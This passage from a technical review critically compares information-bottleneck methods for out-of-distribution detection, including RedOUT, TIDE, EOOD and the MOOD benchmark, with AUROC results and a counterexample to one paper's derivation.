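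The CIFAR results also have a problem because their validation data comes from the test sets. Mondal and colleagues tuned the function on a subset of iSUN, a set of scene photographs that is one of the eight test sets, and used the CIFAR test images as in-distribution validation data.

The benchmark is a weak test of the bottleneck itself. The family of functions came from the theory, but the tuning minimised FPR@95 directly, without computing the loss. A flexible function tuned this way might do well even if the theory were wrong.

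In a separate experiment on compression, Mondal and colleagues added five levels of Gaussian noise to ImageNet pictures, treated the noisy pictures as OOD, and tuned a function for each level. As the noise increased, the bottleneck term of the best function fell, which corresponds to stronger compression. The best compression strength therefore also depends on the OOD inputs, at least for noise.

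### Essential and redundant structure in graphs

Researchers have also adapted the bottleneck to graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. A graph neural network computes each node's representation from its own features and those of its neighbours.

Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy-Aware Test-Time Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that familiar and unfamiliar graphs share much irrelevant structure, which hides the parts that distinguish them. Their method, RedOUT, builds a simplified version of each test graph, called the essential view. This is a coding tree, which sorts the nodes into nested groups so as to minimise the structural entropy

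H = −Σ_v (g_v / vol) log₂(vol_v / vol_parent)

The sum runs over all groups and single nodes v in the tree. g_v is the number of links leaving v, vol_v is the number of link ends inside v, vol_parent is the same count for the group containing v, and vol is the count for the whole graph. For two triangles joined by one link, H is 2.56 bits with no grouping and 1.70 bits with each triangle as a group.

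Let G be the graph, G* its essential view and f the encoding. RedOUT's objective is to minimise

−I(f(G*);f(G)) + I(f(G*);f(G)|Ỹ) + β I(G*;f(G*))

where Ỹ is a pseudo-label that the frozen, pretrained network assigns to the graph. The first term keeps what the view shares with the full graph. The second removes the part of this shared information that the pseudo-label doesn't account for, and the third limits the information taken from the view.

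Despite its purpose, the exact objective is an ordinary bottleneck whose target is a pseudo-label rather than D. The pseudo-label is computed from f(G), so by the chain rule the first two terms sum to −I(f(G*);Ỹ). It is the position of the largest entry in the network's output, and it need not match a real class because the network was pretrained without labels. The connection to structural entropy is also looser than the theory suggests, since structural entropy describes the edges of one graph, while mutual information is an average over a distribution of graphs.

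In practice, RedOUT trains an encoder for the coding tree at test time and uses the training loss, which approximates the first two terms, as the OOD score. The method doesn't need to assume an OOD distribution, but part of the loss compares each graph with others in its batch, so a graph's score can depend on which other graphs are tested with it.

On ten pairs of datasets, RedOUT had an average AUROC of 87.5%, compared with 80.7% for GOOD-D, which trains a network specifically for detection, and 76.9% for GOODAT, an earlier bottleneck method that also works at test time. Hou and colleagues attribute GOODAT's weaker separation to over-compression. RedOUT's largest gain was on a pair of molecular datasets, ClinTox and LIPO, where it reached 86.6%, compared with 69.2% for GOOD-D. RedOUT was not the best on two sets of social networks that come from the same source and differ only in their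 labels, where removing structure does not help because both sets have the same structure. It scored 79.5% there, compared with 81.4% for the best method.

In the ablation, dropping the loss that removes redundancy lowered the average AUROC to 82.3%, and dropping the one that preserves shared information lowered it to 81.8%. Every version kept the coding tree, so the ablation does not show how much the simplified graph contributes by itself.

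### Joint, feature-only and structure-only information

*What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) keeps the class label as the target but selects which label-relevant information to use. It classifies individual nodes in a graph, such as papers in a citation network, from their features and the links between them. A classifier that has learned to rely on only one of these sources will stay confident when the other becomes abnormal. The paper's method, TIDE, tries to keep the information that features and links provide jointly.

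TIDE trains three encoders, which produce a code Z from the features and links together, V from the features alone, and Q from the links alone. Each encoder has its own VIB loss. Further penalties reduce overlap between the three codes and push the features and links towards independence given Z. After training, TIDE discards V and Q, computes the energy score from Z's classifier, and averages it over neighbouring nodes.

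The method rests on the decomposition

I(X,A;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z) + I(A;Y|Z)

which Wang and colleagues derive by assuming that X and A are independent given Z. That assumption is not enough. Let X and A be independent fair bits, let Y record whether they differ, and let Z be constant. The assumption holds, but the left side is 1 bit and every term on the right is zero. The missing bit is exactly the kind of joint information that TIDE aims to keep.

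The ablation is more informative. These are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over several OOD test sets for most datasets:

| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Twitch | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2 | 84.9 | 93.8 | 66.3 | 70.6 |
| VIB | 95.2 | 91.5 | 96.6 | 73.5 | 72.2 |
| VIB and independence penalty | 95.2 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 87.6 | 72.7 |
| Full TIDE | 95.6 | 92.3 | 97.4 | 89.7 | 72.7 |

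On the four citation networks, VIB alone accounts for most of the gain. Across all five datasets, it lowered the average FPR@95 from 63.6% to 45.7%, and full TIDE lowered it to 38.8%. This is some of the best evidence that a bottleneck on the class label can help a detector that uses logits. But VIB also adds a random code and extra layers, so compression may not be the only cause.

The independence penalty added 14 points on Twitch, where the OOD graphs contain users from other regions. Wang and colleagues note that features and links are more strongly correlated in the Twitch data than in the synthetic tests.

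Many of the other tests alter a graph's links or features without introducing an unknown class. When Wang and colleagues held out classes from Cora, TIDE's AUROC was 93.7%, only 0.5 points above ordinary training. GOLD, a method that generates artificial OOD codes, reached 95.4%. DeGEM reached 99.6% on Pubmed with altered features, compared with TIDE's 97.4%. Adding TIDE's losses to these methods often improved them, but it lowered GOLD's AUROC on the held-out classes to 94.9%.

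Wang and colleagues also claim to prove that the bottleneck makes predictions more confident on ID inputs and nearly uniform on OOD inputs, but the claim about OOD inputs does not follow. They argue that the encoder never learned to compress OOD inputs, so their codes must contain more irrelevant information and lead to uncertain predictions. But the loss doesn't constrain those codes, and in the MNIST experiment by Gondkar and colleagues, compression made softmax confidence worse at detecting noise.

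### Choosing a layer with simulated outliers

The block-level score that *EOOD* uses involves no compression. For block l, it is the conditional entropy

H(B_{l−1}|B_l) = H(B_{l−1},B_l) − H(B_l)

where B_l is the output of block l. To choose a block, EOOD cuts training pictures into a 3 × 3 grid, shuffles the tiles, and selects the block that best separates the shuffled pictures from the originals. On one CIFAR-10 network, the tenth block separated ID and OOD pictures better than the last.

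With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, EOOD averaged 95.9% AUROC over six OOD datasets, compared with 94.1% for ReAct, the best of the other methods tested. Its results were less consistent elsewhere. With a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, it reached 95.2% on street numbers but only 68.4% on a set of scenes, where another method reached 90.5%. On ImageNet, it had the best average AUROC with one network (82.9%) but trailed four other methods with the other (77.3%, against 81.5% for the best). Shuffling preserves local textures but breaks up the overall shape, so the chosen block may be poorly suited to an unfamiliar object whose shape is intact. The tests did not include the near-OOD pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

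The choice of layer matters because no later bottleneck can restore information that the layer has lost. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) argues that layers built only for the known classes need not preserve what sets an unknown object apart. Its method therefore uses the output of the last layer before them.

*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, checks whether a network's features hold a usable signal by training a small classifier on them with ID-or-OOD labels. If a linear classifier's AUROC is below 55%, *MOOD* attributes poor detection to the encoder. If it is at least 55% and at least 5 points above the average of 15 detectors trained without such labels, *MOOD* attributes poor detection to the detectors. This check needs labelled OOD examples, so it can reveal a missing signal only for kinds of input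 that someone has already collected.

### What the assumption costs

The method of Mondal and colleagues comes closest to a bottleneck that targets detection, but its results depend on an assumed distribution, noise images or a sample of real OOD data. EOOD depends on shuffled images. In both methods, the detector keeps or reads whatever information separates these stand-ins from in-distribution inputs, and that information may not separate the OOD inputs it receives later. RedOUT and TIDE avoid stand-ins, but RedOUT targets a pseudo-label and TIDE targets the class label.

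The useful information also differed by task. It was in the substructures of molecules, in the relation between features and links on Twitch, and in the size of activations for photographs. None of these studies directly tested the effect of changing the target. That would require training the same encoder twice, once to keep class information and once to keep information about D, and comparing the two on kinds of OOD input that neither had seen.
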